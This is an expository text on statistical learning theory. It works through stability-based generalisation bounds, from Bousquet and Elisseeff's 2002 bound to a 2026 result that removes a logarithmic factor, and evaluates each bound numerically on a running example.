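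Hypothesis stability only concerns the model's behaviour on a fresh example, which is not enough to control the training error. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2002) gives a nearest-neighbour rule as a counterexample. The inputs lie between 0 and 1. The rule copies the label of the nearest training input if that input is closer than some tiny distance d, and otherwise answers "yes". With n = 10,000, d = 0.00000001 and evenly spread inputs, the models from two neighbouring samples disagree on at most 0.000004% of inputs. The rule makes no mistakes on its training data, because every training input is its own nearest neighbour. But if half of all correct answers are "no", it is wrong on almost half of new inputs, so the gap is at least 0.4998.

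This example does not undermine the leave-one-out estimate, which scores each zᵢ with the model trained without it, so memorising zᵢ does not improve the score. Hypothesis stability is also convenient for methods that combine several models. Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019) showed in *Stacking and Stability* that the hypothesis stability of stacking, in which one model learns to combine the predictions of others, is the product of the stabilities of the base models and the combiner.

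Pointwise hypothesis stability tests the model on the removed example, where memorising does show. Bousquet and Elisseeff used it to bound the average squared gap by a quantity of order M²/n + Mγ′, where γ′ is the pointwise hypothesis stability. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared gap (a step known as Chebyshev's inequality) gives, with confidence 1 − δ and up to constants,

|gap| ≤ √((M²/n + Mγ′)/δ).

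For n = 10,000, γ′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.0, so the bound is again useless. It falls to 0.14 if γ′ = 0.0001. The rare memoriser shows why γ′ rather than γ′² appears under the root. A change of size 1 that occurs with probability 0.02 adds 0.02 to both the average change and the average squared change. With γ′ = 0.02 and δ just below 0.02, the bound and the gap are both about 1.

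An algorithm that is stable under removing an example is also stable under replacing one, with a bound at most twice as large. The converse does not hold, as *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) notes. For example, an algorithm that returns the average of its n examples when n is even and 0 when n is odd is stable under replacement but not under removal.

### Stability for almost every sample

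Kutin and Niyogi call an algorithm weakly (γ, p)-hypothesis stable if, for all but a fraction p of random samples and replacements, the loss changes by at most γ on every test example.

Suppose ERM chooses between two classifiers, one wrong on 20% of examples and the other on 25%, by picking whichever makes fewer mistakes on the training data. With n = 10,000, the expected numbers of mistakes are 2,000 and 2,500. Replacing one example changes the difference between the counts by at most 2, so it can change the choice only if the counts are within 2 of a tie. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is below 5 in a million, so weak hypothesis stability holds with γ = 0 and p < 0.000005. On a sample near a tie, however, replacing one example can change the choice and so change the loss on some example by 1, which makes the uniform stability constant 1.

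This works because one classifier is clearly better. If each classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, and they are never wrong on the same ones, their mistake counts differ by at most 2 in about 3% of samples, and this share falls only as 1/√n. Kutin and Niyogi therefore assume a unique best classifier, which makes p fall exponentially with n.

Their theorem needs γ = c/n for a constant c, and p no larger than e^(−Kn) for some K > 0. Then, for large enough n and for τ within a certain range,

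P(|gap| > τ) ≤ 4 exp(−τ²n / (160(2c + M)²)).

The proof extends McDiarmid's inequality, under which a function of n independent inputs is close to its average with high probability if no single input can change it by much. The extension allows occasional large jumps only if they are exponentially rare, so it does not cover an algorithm that memorises on 2% of samples.

The two classifiers have c = 0 and M = 1, so at δ = 0.01 the formula gives 0.31, assuming that n = 10,000 is large enough. Hoeffding's inequality for two fixed models gives 0.017. The theorem has the right dependence on n and δ, but its constant is about 18 times too large. It is useful for algorithms that have no short list of models to check.

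Even this notion is too strict for some sensible algorithms. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct answer is "yes" from some unknown point upwards. A learner places its threshold between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" in the sample, at a position that depends on the average of all the inputs. Replacing any example shifts the threshold slightly, which changes the learner's answer for inputs between the old and new thresholds. The largest change in loss is then 1 for practically every sample, though hardly any test example is affected.

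Kutin and Niyogi therefore introduced training stability, which depends only on the loss on examples in the two samples. They prove a similar exponential bound from it, with 1440(c + M)² in the denominator, which gives 0.93 for c = 0 and the running values. This bound also requires exceptions to be exponentially rare. For the threshold learner, an exception occurs when the model gets the incoming example wrong before training on it. With evenly spread inputs, this has a probability of order 1/n, which is too high for the theorem in this form to apply.

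### Controlling the moments

Between the average change and the largest change lies a whole scale. Celisse and Guedj (2016), in *Stability revisited*, introduced L^q stability, which for a fresh example z is

γ_q = (E|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)|^q)^(1/q).

At q = 1, γ_q is hypothesis stability. As q increases, γ_q gives more weight to rare large changes, but it never exceeds the uniform stability under removal. For the algorithm that memorises on 2% of samples, γ₁ = 0.039, γ₂ = 0.20 and γ₁₀ = 0.72, and γ_q approaches 1 as q increases further. An algorithm whose γ_q stays small as q increases does not have such rare failures on fresh examples.

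Celisse and Guedj derived exponential bounds for the leave-one-out estimate in this way, with ridge regression as their first application. (Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the parameters.) Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári then proved a general bound. If the moments of the instability do not grow too fast with q, the leave-one-out estimate differs from the population risk, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, by at most

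γ₁ + 4 √((nγ₂² + C₁) ln(2/δ)) + C₂ ln(2/δ),

where C₁ and C₂ depend on how fast the moments grow. The nearest-neighbour rule that copies labels satisfies the growth condition, so for the training error they add a second set of coefficients, which measure the change in loss on the removed example itself.

This gives logarithmic dependence on δ without uniform stability, and in principle one can estimate the low moments from data, whereas computing a worst case over all samples is intractable. But the bound contains √n·γ₂. With n = 10,000 and γ₂ = 0.01, that product is 1, and the middle term alone exceeds 9. The bound is useful only when γ₂ is near 1/n. The same is true of the 2002 bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff, to which Feldman and Vondrák compare it.

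### Losses without a cap

Moments are needed when the loss has no upper limit M. Suppose the numbers in the toy problem come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 instead of lying between 0 and 1. Replacing z with z′ changes the average by |z − z′|/n, which is typically about 0.0001 for n = 10,000. But z′ can be arbitrarily large, so the change has no upper bound, and α and γ are infinite. Ridge regression with unbounded outcomes is not uniformly stable for the same reason, but Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári used moments to derive exponential tail bounds for it.

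Later work relaxed the assumptions on the tails. *Algorithmic Stability Unleashed* (2024) covers changes in the loss with sub-Weibull tails, meaning that the probability of a change larger than t falls at least as fast as exp(−tᵃ), up to scaling, for some a > 0, so all moments are finite. *Stability beyond bounded differences* (Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, 2026) requires only a finite moment of some order q ≥ 2, which allows data with rare but very large outliers.

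Their condition uses two functions. H(z, z′) caps the change in loss on any test example when z′ replaces z in the sample, and G(z, z′) caps the difference between the losses of one model on z and z′. Write ‖H‖_q for (E H^q)^(1/q). Leaving out constants, the gap is with confidence 1 − δ at most

E H + (√n ‖H‖₂ + ‖G‖₂/√n) √ln(1/δ) + (n^(1/q) ‖H‖_q + n^(1/q − 1) ‖G‖_q) δ^(−1/q).

The middle part has the usual logarithmic form. The last part comes from heavy tails and grows like a power of 1/δ. For q = 4, the factor δ^(−1/q) is 3.2 at δ = 0.01 and 100 at δ = 0.00000001. Which part is larger depends on n. With n = 10,000 and ‖H‖₂ = ‖H‖₄, the heavy-tailed contribution of H exceeds the logarithmic one only when δ is below about one in a million, so at everyday confidence levels the outliers add little to the bound. The factor √n is the more serious limitation, since at the same n, ‖H‖₂ = 0.01 already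 makes the bound 1 or more. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the change in loss must shrink faster than 1/√n for their bound to vanish.

They tested whether the gap really grows as a power of 1/δ by simulating ridge regression with five inputs and heavy-tailed noise, estimating tail probabilities from 50,000 random draws. They divided the probability that the absolute gap exceeds y by the probability that it exceeds 1.5y. This ratio keeps growing with y if the tail is exponential but approaches a constant if it is polynomial. In their two settings the squared loss had finite moments up to order 1.1 and 2.2, which predicts ratios of 1.56 and 2.44. The ratio first rose and then levelled off near the predicted values. The first setting has fewer than the two moments that the bound above requires, and they prove a separate inequality for it, also with a polynomial tail.

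## How does uniform stability give a high-probability bound, and how tight is it?

Suppose an algorithm has uniform stability γ and a loss between 0 and M. From 2002 to 2026, each new general bound on its generalisation gap had roughly the same shape. With confidence 1 − δ and up to constants,

|gap| ≤ (stability term) + M √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The sampling term on the right is the error of a model fixed in advance, and it is 0.021 in the running example. Researchers have improved the bound by tightening the stability term. The most important case is γ = 1/√n, where tuning tends to put γ and where the running example lies.

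### McDiarmid's inequality

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) treat the generalisation gap as a function of the n training examples and apply McDiarmid's inequality to it. The inequality covers any function of n independent inputs that changes by at most c when one input changes. Such a function exceeds its mean by more than c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ.

To find c, replace one training example. The population risk moves by at most γ. In the empirical risk, the n − 1 shared examples each change their loss by at most γ. The loss on the replaced example can change by as much as M, but it carries a weight of only 1/n. So c = 2γ + M/n. The mean of the gap is at most γ, and therefore, with confidence 1 − δ,

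gap ≤ γ + (2γ + M/n) √(n ln(1/δ)/2).

In the running example, the right-hand side of the bound is 3.06, about three times the largest gap that a loss between 0 and 1 allows. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) restates the 2002 theorem with 4γ in place of 2γ, which gives 6.1. The larger constant comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition of stability, which is based on removing a training point.

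The bound is good when γ is about 1/n. In the toy problem, where γ is at most 0.0001, it gives 0.046. But when γ = 1/√n, the product γ√n is always 1, so the bound stays near 3 however much data there is. This happens because McDiarmid's inequality uses only the fact that each of the n replacements can change the gap by 2γ, and it allows these changes to add up like the steps of a random walk, to a total of order γ√n.

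### Choosing the worst of many runs

Feldman and Vondrak reduced the stability term to √(Mγ ln(1/δ)) with a technique from differential privacy. If the gap exceeds t on 1% of samples, then running the algorithm on 100 independent samples gives at least one gap above t with probability 63%. The largest of the 100 gaps therefore averages at least 0.63t, counting negative gaps as 0, so an upper bound on this average also bounds t.

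The bound on the average gap applies to the output of any stable algorithm, so it would also apply to the run with the largest gap if a procedure could pick that run stably. Taking the maximum is not stable, because replacing one example can change which run has the largest gap. The proof therefore picks a run at random, favouring large gaps, with probability proportional to exp(ε · gap/(2c)), where c = 2γ + 1/n for M = 1. Privacy researchers call this rule the exponential mechanism. Replacing one example changes each run's chance of selection by a factor of at most e^ε, so for small ε the selection adds about ε to the instability. On average, the chosen gap is smaller than the largest by about (2c/ε) ln(1/δ).

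The two costs add up to ε + 2c ln(1/δ)/ε. The best choice of ε makes them equal, which gives 2√(2c ln(1/δ)), of order √(γ ln(1/δ)). The 100 runs exist only in the proof, and nobody has to carry them out. The theorem for M = 1 is

gap ≤ 8 √((2γ + 1/n) ln(8/δ)),

with confidence 1 − δ. At γ = 1/√n this bound shrinks as n grows, though only like n^(−1/4).

In 2019, Feldman and Vondrák gave a much shorter proof of a bound of the same order. They split the sample into blocks of m examples and hold everything outside one block fixed. The gap on that block then behaves like the gap of an algorithm trained on m examples, so the 2002 bound limits it to about γ√m + 1/√m. The overall gap is essentially an average over the blocks, so it is no larger than the largest block gap. The bound γ√m + 1/√m is smallest at m = 1/γ, where it equals 2√γ. In the running example, each block has 100 examples and the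 bound is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, compared with 1 + 0.01 for the undivided sample.

### Shrinking the sample and the range together

The main idea of the 2019 paper is to shrink the range of the loss as well, and to repeat the process. In the running example with blocks of 2,500 examples, McDiarmid's inequality shows that the loss on any one test example is, with high probability, within about γ√2,500 = 0.5 of its average over training samples. Subtracting this average from the loss leaves a remainder that can be clamped to a window of width about 0.5. The average is a fixed function of the test example, so it adds only an ordinary sampling error of about 1/√2,500 = 0.02.

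The remaining problem is of the same kind, with a quarter of the examples, half the range and the same γ. In the next round there are 625 examples, the range drops to 0.25, and the sampling error is again 0.5/√625 = 0.02. Every round adds the same multiple of γ, and log₄ n rounds reduce the blocks to single examples. With n = 10,000, this takes about seven rounds and adds about 0.14 in total. The number of rounds gives the factor ln n in the 2019 bound. Each bound must also hold in all the blocks at once, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(n/δ). The stability term is therefore of order γ ln n ln(n/δ).

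Clamping can shift the function's mean away from zero, and subtracting the new mean can double the stability parameter in each round. Feldman and Vondrák solved this by letting the window's position depend on the sample, choosing it to keep the mean at zero. They show that the position moves by at most γ when one example changes, so the clamped function is as stable as the original.

At γ = 1/√n the bound falls like 1/√n up to logarithms, the same rate as the sampling term.

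### The 2020 proof

Bousquet and colleagues' proof, posted in 2019 and published in 2020, keeps the nested blocks but avoids clamping and doesn't require a bound to hold on every block simultaneously. It gives a stability term of order γ ln n ln(1/δ).

They begin by replacing the gap with a sum of better-behaved terms. Let Sⁱ again be the sample with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example, here called z′ᵢ, and define

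gᵢ = E[ R(A(Sⁱ)) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ) ],

where the average is over z′ᵢ only. This is the gap as measured on the single example zᵢ, for a model that was not trained on it. Replacing S with Sⁱ changes each loss by at most γ, so n times the gap differs from g₁ + … + gₙ by at most 2γn. The terms have three useful properties:

- The average of gᵢ over zᵢ, with all other examples fixed, is 0, because zᵢ is a fresh example for the model A(Sⁱ).
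- Replacing any other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.
- The average of gᵢ over all the other examples, with zᵢ fixed, lies between −M and M.

These properties make the terms almost uncorrelated. Let Sʲ be the sample with zⱼ replaced. Then, for i ≠ j,

E[gᵢ gⱼ] = E[ (gᵢ(S) − gᵢ(Sʲ)) (gⱼ(S) − gⱼ(Sⁱ)) ] ≤ (2γ)².

Multiplying out the right-hand side verifies the equality. Each of the three extra products averages to zero, because one factor does not depend on the example over which the other factor averages to zero. In the running example, gᵢ can be as large as 1, but the average product of two different terms is at most 0.0004. The 2002 argument does not use how small this average is. Bousquet and colleagues point out that it would give the same stability term if all n terms were copies of a single random variable.

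Weak correlation already gives a bound without logarithms of n. Adding up all pairs, the mean square of (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n is at most 4γ² + M²/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, with confidence 1 − δ,

|gap| ≤ 2γ + √((4γ² + M²/n)/δ).

In the running example this is 0.24. Feldman and Vondrak had proved a mean-square bound of the same order in 2018, 16γ² + 2/n for M = 1. Replacing the factor 1/√δ with ln(1/δ) requires bounding higher moments.

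‖X‖_p denotes (E|X|^p)^(1/p). We want to show that ‖g₁ + … + gₙ‖_p grows only linearly in p. Markov's inequality with p = ln(1/δ) then gives the logarithmic factor, as before.

Assume that n is a power of 2. Pair up the examples, then pair up the pairs, and so on until one block contains the whole sample. For an example i and a level l, let gᵢˡ be the average of gᵢ over all the other examples in the block of size 2ˡ that contains i. At level 0 nothing is averaged, so gᵢ⁰ = gᵢ. At the top level only the dependence on zᵢ is left. The difference between the two ends is therefore the sum of the steps gᵢˡ − gᵢˡ⁺¹, and the proof bounds each level of steps separately:

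1. The step from level l to level l + 1 averages over 2ˡ further examples, each of which can change the value by at most 2γ. McDiarmid's inequality makes the step of order γ√(p·2ˡ).
2. Fix all the examples outside one block of size 2ˡ. Each step for an example in the block now depends on that example alone, so the 2ˡ steps are independent with mean zero. Their sum is larger than a single step by a factor of only √(p·2ˡ), which makes it of order pγ·2ˡ.
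3. There are n/2ˡ blocks. Adding their sizes with the triangle inequality gives pγn, which does not depend on l.
4. There are log₂ n levels, and adding them with the triangle inequality gives pγn log₂ n.

The averages that remain at the top level are n independent numbers between −M and M, and they contribute the sampling term.

Ignoring factors of p, each level contributes about the same amount in the running example. In blocks of 64, a step has size 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, the 64 steps of a block sum to about 0.64, and the 156 blocks together give 100. In blocks of 1,024, a step has size 0.32, a block sums to about 10, and the ten blocks again give 100. Dividing by n gives 0.01 per level. The triangle inequality adds the levels as though they all peaked on the same samples, which is the only reason for the factor ln n. The second moment has no such factor, so Bousquet and colleagues asked whether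 it could be removed from the higher moments too.

### Removing the last ln n

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved in November 2026 that it can. They first subtract from each gᵢ the part that depends on zᵢ alone. The remainder, hᵢ, averages to zero over zᵢ with the other examples fixed, and also over the other examples with zᵢ fixed. Their theorem gives, for every p ≥ 2,

‖h₁ + … + hₙ‖_p ≤ 15p · n · 2γ.

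The proof splits every function of the sample into pieces, one for each subset J of the examples, instead of using blocks. The piece for J depends only on the examples in J and averages to zero over each of them. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are fair coin flips with values ±1, the product z₁z₂ is a piece for the pair {1, 2}. Because hᵢ has mean zero in both senses, it contains only pieces for subsets that include i and at least one other example.

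The next step turns the norm into an average against a test function. ‖X‖_p is the largest value of E[X·f] over functions f with ‖f‖_q = 1, where q = p/(p − 1). A piece of hᵢ on a subset of size |J| shows up whenever one of the |J| − 1 other members is replaced, so the proof gives each of them a share 1/(|J| − 1) of the credit. This produces the identity

E[(h₁ + … + hₙ) f] = Σ E[ (change in hᵢ when zⱼ is replaced) · K_ij f ],

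where the sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j. Here K_ij f is a reweighted form of the mixed difference f(S) − f(Sⁱ) − f(Sʲ) + f(Sⁱʲ), and Sⁱʲ is the sample with both examples replaced. The change in hᵢ is at most 2γ by stability. What remains is to show that the average sizes of all the K_ij f add up to at most 15pn, although there are about n² of them.

To do this without a separate loss in the bound for each pair or level, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen draw the pair (i, j) at random and treat all the mixed differences as a single operator T applied to f. They prove that T never increases the root mean square and that |Tf| exceeds t with probability at most 5E|f|/t.

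For the probability bound, the proof splits f into two parts. One part has a small mean square, so the first fact covers it. The other part has mixed differences that vanish unless an auxiliary function u is nonzero at one of the four samples S, Sⁱ, Sʲ and Sⁱʲ. At each sample, u is nonzero with probability at most E|f|/t, because all four have the same distribution. The probability that u is nonzero at one or more of them is therefore at most 4E|f|/t, however many pairs there are. A standard interpolation between the two facts then bounds T in the norm ‖·‖_q with a constant of order 1/(q − 1) = p − 1, which gives the linear growth in p without a ln n factor.

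Going back to the gap, with confidence 1 − δ for δ ≤ e^(−2),

|gap| ≤ 2γ + e (30γ ln(1/δ) + 2M √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

The stability term is now of order γ ln(1/δ). Up to constants, this bound also implies the 2018 one, because the gap never exceeds M and the smaller of M and γ ln(1/δ) is at most their geometric mean, √(Mγ ln(1/δ)). Bousquet and colleagues had used the same argument to recover the 2018 bound up to a factor of √ln n.

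The theorem also holds when the hᵢ are vectors of any dimension, so if the gradients are stable, it bounds the difference between the gradients of the population and empirical risk in the same way.

### Variance in place of range

The sampling term M√(ln(1/δ)/n) assumes the worst about the loss. If the learned model has nearly the same loss on every example, an average over 10,000 of them is much more accurate than the range M suggests. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen therefore use Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, and obtain

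|gap| ≤ 84γ ln(e²/δ) + 2 √(V ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4M ln(e²/δ)/n,

where V is the variance of the learned model's loss over fresh examples. For a loss between 0 and M, V is at most R(M − R), where R is the model's population risk, and so never more than M²/4. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of new examples has V ≈ 0.01. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the last two terms then add up to 0.008, whereas the worst case V = 1/4 gives 0.028.

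*Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) already gave a bound with M·R in place of V, which is just as good for a model with low risk. Using V also tightens the bound for a model with high risk if its loss varies little. If the loss is always between 0.49 and 0.51, V is at most 0.0001 while M·R is about 0.5, so replacing M·R with V reduces the square-root term from about 0.036 to 0.0005.

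A similar refinement applies to γ. If replacing the j-th example changes the loss by at most γⱼ, the stability term contains the root mean square of the γⱼ rather than the largest. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 examples have γⱼ = 0.01 and the rest have 0.001, as might happen when a few trusted examples get ten times the weight. The root mean square is then 0.0014, which makes the stability term about seven times smaller.

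### Lower bounds

The first evidence that the factor ln(1/δ) is necessary came with the 2020 proof. Bousquet and colleagues took n independent coin flips zᵢ = ±1 and set

gᵢ = M zᵢ + (b/2) zᵢ (sum of all the other flips),

where b plays the role of 2γ. These functions have all three properties that the proof uses. If U is the sum of all the flips, the gᵢ add up to MU + (b/2)(U² − n). U is close to normal with standard deviation √n, so U² exceeds n by a factor of order ln(1/δ) with probability δ. The p-th moment norm of the sum is of order pnb + M√(pn) for p up to n, so no proof that relies on the three properties alone can do better.

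This does not settle the question for learning algorithms, because a single gᵢ can be as large as b(n − 1)/2 + M, or about 101 for b = 0.02. If a learning algorithm's loss is between 0 and 1, every gᵢ is between −1 and 1. To see why this matters, suppose an algorithm is trained on n coin flips, coded as ±1 with sum U, and returns a model whose loss on a flip x is ½ − (γ/2)xU. Replacing one flip changes U by at most 2, so the uniform stability is γ. The population risk is ½ and the gap is γU²/(2n), which has the tail we are looking for. But the loss stays between 0 and 1 only while γ|U| ≤ 1, and then the gap is at most |U|/(2n), which is the sampling error of a fixed model that is right on heads and wrong on tails.

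Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave an actual learning problem in which the generalisation gap is of order γ + M/√n. Each input points forwards or backwards along one of 4n² directions, and the correct prediction is the input itself. The algorithm's prediction is close to zero, but along each direction in the sample it moves by about γ towards the training example. With so many directions, probably none occurs twice in the sample, and the move then reduces the loss on every training example. On new data, the move reduces the loss on one side of a direction exactly as much as it increases it on the other, so the population risk does not change.

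For the sampling part, inputs in half of the directions are twice as long as the others and have twice the loss, so a sample with extra short inputs has a lower training loss. Altogether, the gap is at least γ/4 + M/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. In the running example, the gap is at least 0.0028 on at least 4.7% of samples, so no bound below 0.0028 can hold at 99% confidence for every algorithm with γ = 0.01. Feldman and Vondrak had already remarked in 2018 that an average error of this order is easy to see. Neither result shows how the gap must grow as δ shrinks.

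Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen supplied that part with an example in which each data point has an enormous number of yes/no features. Each feature is a fair coin flip, and any two are independent. The algorithm counts how many training examples have each feature and changes the loss only when a count passes three quarters of the sample, which is 7,500 in the running example. Each additional training example with that feature lowers the loss by γ/2 on all examples that have it, up to a cap of M/8. Replacing one training example changes each count by at most 1, so the loss stays stable.

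If one feature passes the threshold by r, more than three quarters of the training examples benefit from the reduction but only half of new ones do. The gap from this effect is therefore at least γr/8, as long as the cap is not reached. There are enough features that some feature passes the threshold with a small but constant probability. This far out in the tail, each further count lowers the probability by a factor of at most 8, so the probability of an excess r is at least 1/(64 · 8^(r−1)). A gap of order γr therefore has a probability that is exponentially small in r. The simple coin-flip model could not produce this tail within the range of the loss.

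An additional coin flip in each data point contributes the sampling error. Altogether, for every p ≥ 1, the gap is at least

(1/256) · min(M, γp + M√(p/n))

with probability at least e^(−p). One learning problem works for all p. Combined with the upper bound, this shows that the largest possible p-th moment norm of the gap is of order min(M, γp + M√(p/n)). This agrees with Dewasurendra's result on the factor ln(1/δ).

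The example is artificial, since it needs more than 10^500 features when n = 10,000 and the theorem places no limit on the algorithm's computation. It shows how large the gap can be when we know only γ. Algorithms with more structure, such as linear predictors with argument stability, may still have smaller gaps.

### The bounds in numbers

The table evaluates every bound on the running example. The first column of numbers sets all constants to 1 and includes the sampling term. The next uses the constants from the proofs. The last column gives the number of examples at which the proved bound falls below 1 when γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.01.

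| Bound | Stability term for M = 1 | Constants set to 1 | Proved constants | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ √(n ln(1/δ)) | 2.2 | 3.1 | no number is enough |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(γ ln(1/δ)) | 0.24 | 2.9 | 730,000 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ ln n ln(n/δ) | 1.3 | 144 | 6 billion |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2020 | γ ln n ln(1/δ) | 0.45 | 60 | 130 million |
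| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ ln(1/δ) | 0.068 | 3.9 | 150,000 |
| Mean square with Chebyshev's inequality | γ/√δ | 0.20 | 0.24 | 600 |

A bound with a better rate can still be larger at a given n. Even with all constants set to 1, the 2018 bound is smaller than the 2019 and 2020 bounds in the running example. At γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.01, the 2020 bound becomes smaller than the 2018 bound only at about 700,000 examples.

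The 2026 entry under proved constants comes from the formula 2γ + e(30γ ln(1/δ) + 2M√(ln(1/δ)/n)). The 30γ is the theorem's constant 15 multiplied by each term's sensitivity, 2γ, and the e comes from Markov's inequality. At γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.01 the bound is 389/√n, which drops below 1 at n ≈ 151,000. The version with 84γ ln(e²/δ) is convenient but looser. It gives 5.6 in the running example and needs about 310,000 examples to drop below 1.

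For 10,000 examples at γ = 0.01, the 2026 theorem gives no guarantee with its proved constants. If the constants were 1, a training loss of 0.20 would guarantee a population risk of at most 0.27. The theorem establishes how the worst-case gap grows with γ, n and ln(1/δ), but it leaves the constant factor undetermined. The coefficient of γ ln(1/δ) is about 82 in the upper bound and 1/256 in the lower bound, a ratio of about 20,000.

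The constant is large partly because the last step of the proof simplifies the bound. Here p = ln(1/δ) = 4.6, so the theorem has a factor of 15p = 69, while the bound just before that step has a factor of 43. Using 43 lowers the bound in the running example from 3.9 to 2.5 and the number of examples needed from 151,000 to about 61,000. A sharper analysis of the operator T could lower the factor further.

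For the running example, Chebyshev's inequality gives the best guarantee in the table. It uses only the weak correlation of the gᵢ, and its constants are small because the proof does little more than add up n² covariances. Its weakness is the factor 1/√δ, which matters only when δ is very small. At γ = 1/√n, the 2026 bound with its published constants is smaller only when δ is below about five in a million. At that δ, both bounds need about a million examples to fall below 1.

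## Does argument stability give a stronger high-probability bound than uniform stability?

Argument stability gives a stronger bound for linear prediction. Liu and colleagues proved one whose stability term grows like √ln(1/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), with constants small enough to give a useful guarantee in the running example. Argument stability doesn't give a stronger bound for convex Lipschitz losses in general, because a variant of the worst-case problem for uniform stability is also argument stable.

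Bousquet and colleagues call a bound's dependence on δ subgaussian if δ enters only through √ln(1/δ), and sub-exponential if it enters through ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.01 the two factors are 2.1 and 4.6, and at δ = 10⁻⁸ they are 4.3 and 18.4.

### How far the learned parameters stray from their mean

Let w̄ be the average of A(S) over all possible training samples. It depends on the algorithm and the distribution but not on the sample at hand. Suppose that A has uniform argument stability α, so replacing one example moves A(S) by at most α. Now reveal the training examples one at a time, and after each one take the average of A(S) over the examples still hidden. This average starts at w̄ and ends at A(S), so A(S) − w̄ is a sum of n steps. No step is longer than α, and each step averages to zero given the earlier ones. (A sequence of averages with this property is a martingale.)

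Such steps mostly cancel. The cross terms in the squared length of their sum vanish on average, so the mean square of ‖A(S) − w̄‖ is at most nα² in any number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues use a 1994 inequality of Pinelis for vector-valued martingales to get a bound for a single sample. With confidence 1 − δ,

‖A(S) − w̄‖ ≤ r, where r = α √(2n ln(2/δ)).

The algorithmic hypothesis class is the ball of radius r around w̄. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the algorithm outputs a model in this ball, so it is enough to bound the generalisation gap for every model in it. This still uses uniform convergence, but argument stability reduces the set it must cover from the whole hypothesis class to the ball.

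### The complexity of a small ball

As before, the prediction is ⟨w, x⟩, the loss is L-Lipschitz in that prediction, and every input has norm at most B. The Rademacher complexity of a set H of such predictors is

ℜ(H) = E max over w in H of (1/n) [σ₁⟨w, x₁⟩ + … + σₙ⟨w, xₙ⟩],

where each σᵢ is 1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. It measures how closely the best predictor in H can follow random labels. If a set contains a good fit to any noise, a low training loss within it is weak evidence of a low population risk.

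For the ball around w̄, the calculation takes three steps.

1. Write w = w̄ + v with ‖v‖ ≤ r. The part from w̄ is the same for every w in the ball and averages to zero over the signs.
2. The rest is ⟨v, σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ⟩/n, which is at most r/n times the length of the signed sum.
3. The random signs make the inputs partly cancel, so the signed sum has an average length of at most B√n.

Hence ℜ is at most rB/√n = αB√(2 ln(2/δ)), because the √n in the radius r cancels. The 2002 bound for uniform stability contains the same random-walk factor of √n, with nothing to cancel it.

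Two standard facts complete the proof. First, the expected value of the largest gap in the ball is at most 2Lℜ. Second, the ball does not move when the sample changes, so replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most M/n, and McDiarmid's inequality then adds only the usual sampling error. The result holds with confidence 1 − 2δ, with one δ for samples that send the algorithm outside the ball and the other for sampling error:

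gap ≤ 2LB √(2 ln(2/δ)) α + M √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

### The bound in numbers

In the running example, with B = 1 and α = 0.01, the two terms are 0.065 and 0.015, so the bound is 0.080 at 98% confidence. For 99% confidence, each failure probability must be 0.005, which raises the bound to 0.086. If the training loss is 0.20, the population risk is then at most 0.29 at 99% confidence.

With proved constants, uniform stability alone gave at best 0.24, from Chebyshev's inequality, and the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave 3.9. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, which they posted in August 2026, contains an earlier version of their bound that gives 4.2. When α = 1/√n, the linear-prediction bound falls below 1 at about 74 examples, compared with 600 for Chebyshev's inequality and 150,000 for the 2026 theorem.

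Part of this advantage belongs to linear prediction, not to stability. The same three steps apply to a ball of radius R around the origin and give

gap ≤ 2LBR/√n + M √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

for every model in it. If the parameters must lie in the unit ball, this is 0.035, less than half of 0.086. At 99% confidence the ball around w̄ has radius 3.5, so it contains the whole unit ball, and argument stability has excluded nothing.

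Argument stability helps when the allowed set is larger. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), where the label y is 1 or −1, plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². With λ = 0.02, the strong-convexity argument gives α ≤ 0.01. The hinge loss is 1 at the origin, so the minimiser lies within 1/√λ ≈ 7.1 of it. If we evaluate the classifier with the loss that rises gradually from 0 to 1, which is also 1-Lipschitz, uniform convergence over the ball of radius 7.1 bounds the gap by 0.16, and the ball around w̄ gives 0.086. In general, the ball around w̄ is smaller than the ball around the origin once λn exceeds 8 ln(2/δ), which is about 42 for δ = 0.01.

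Liu and colleagues also prove a version for models with a very low training loss. For any a > 1, with confidence 1 − 2δ,

R(A(S)) ≤ (a/(a − 1)) R̂(A(S)) + 8LB √(2 ln(2/δ)) α + (6a + 8) M ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The sampling term is now of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, because a loss between 0 and M with a low mean also has a low variance. With a = 2, δ = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and a training loss of zero, the population risk is at most 0.006, while the first bound gives 0.016. The factor 2 on the training loss makes this version worse once the training loss exceeds about 0.01. It is also worse when α = 0.01, because the stability term alone is then 0.26.

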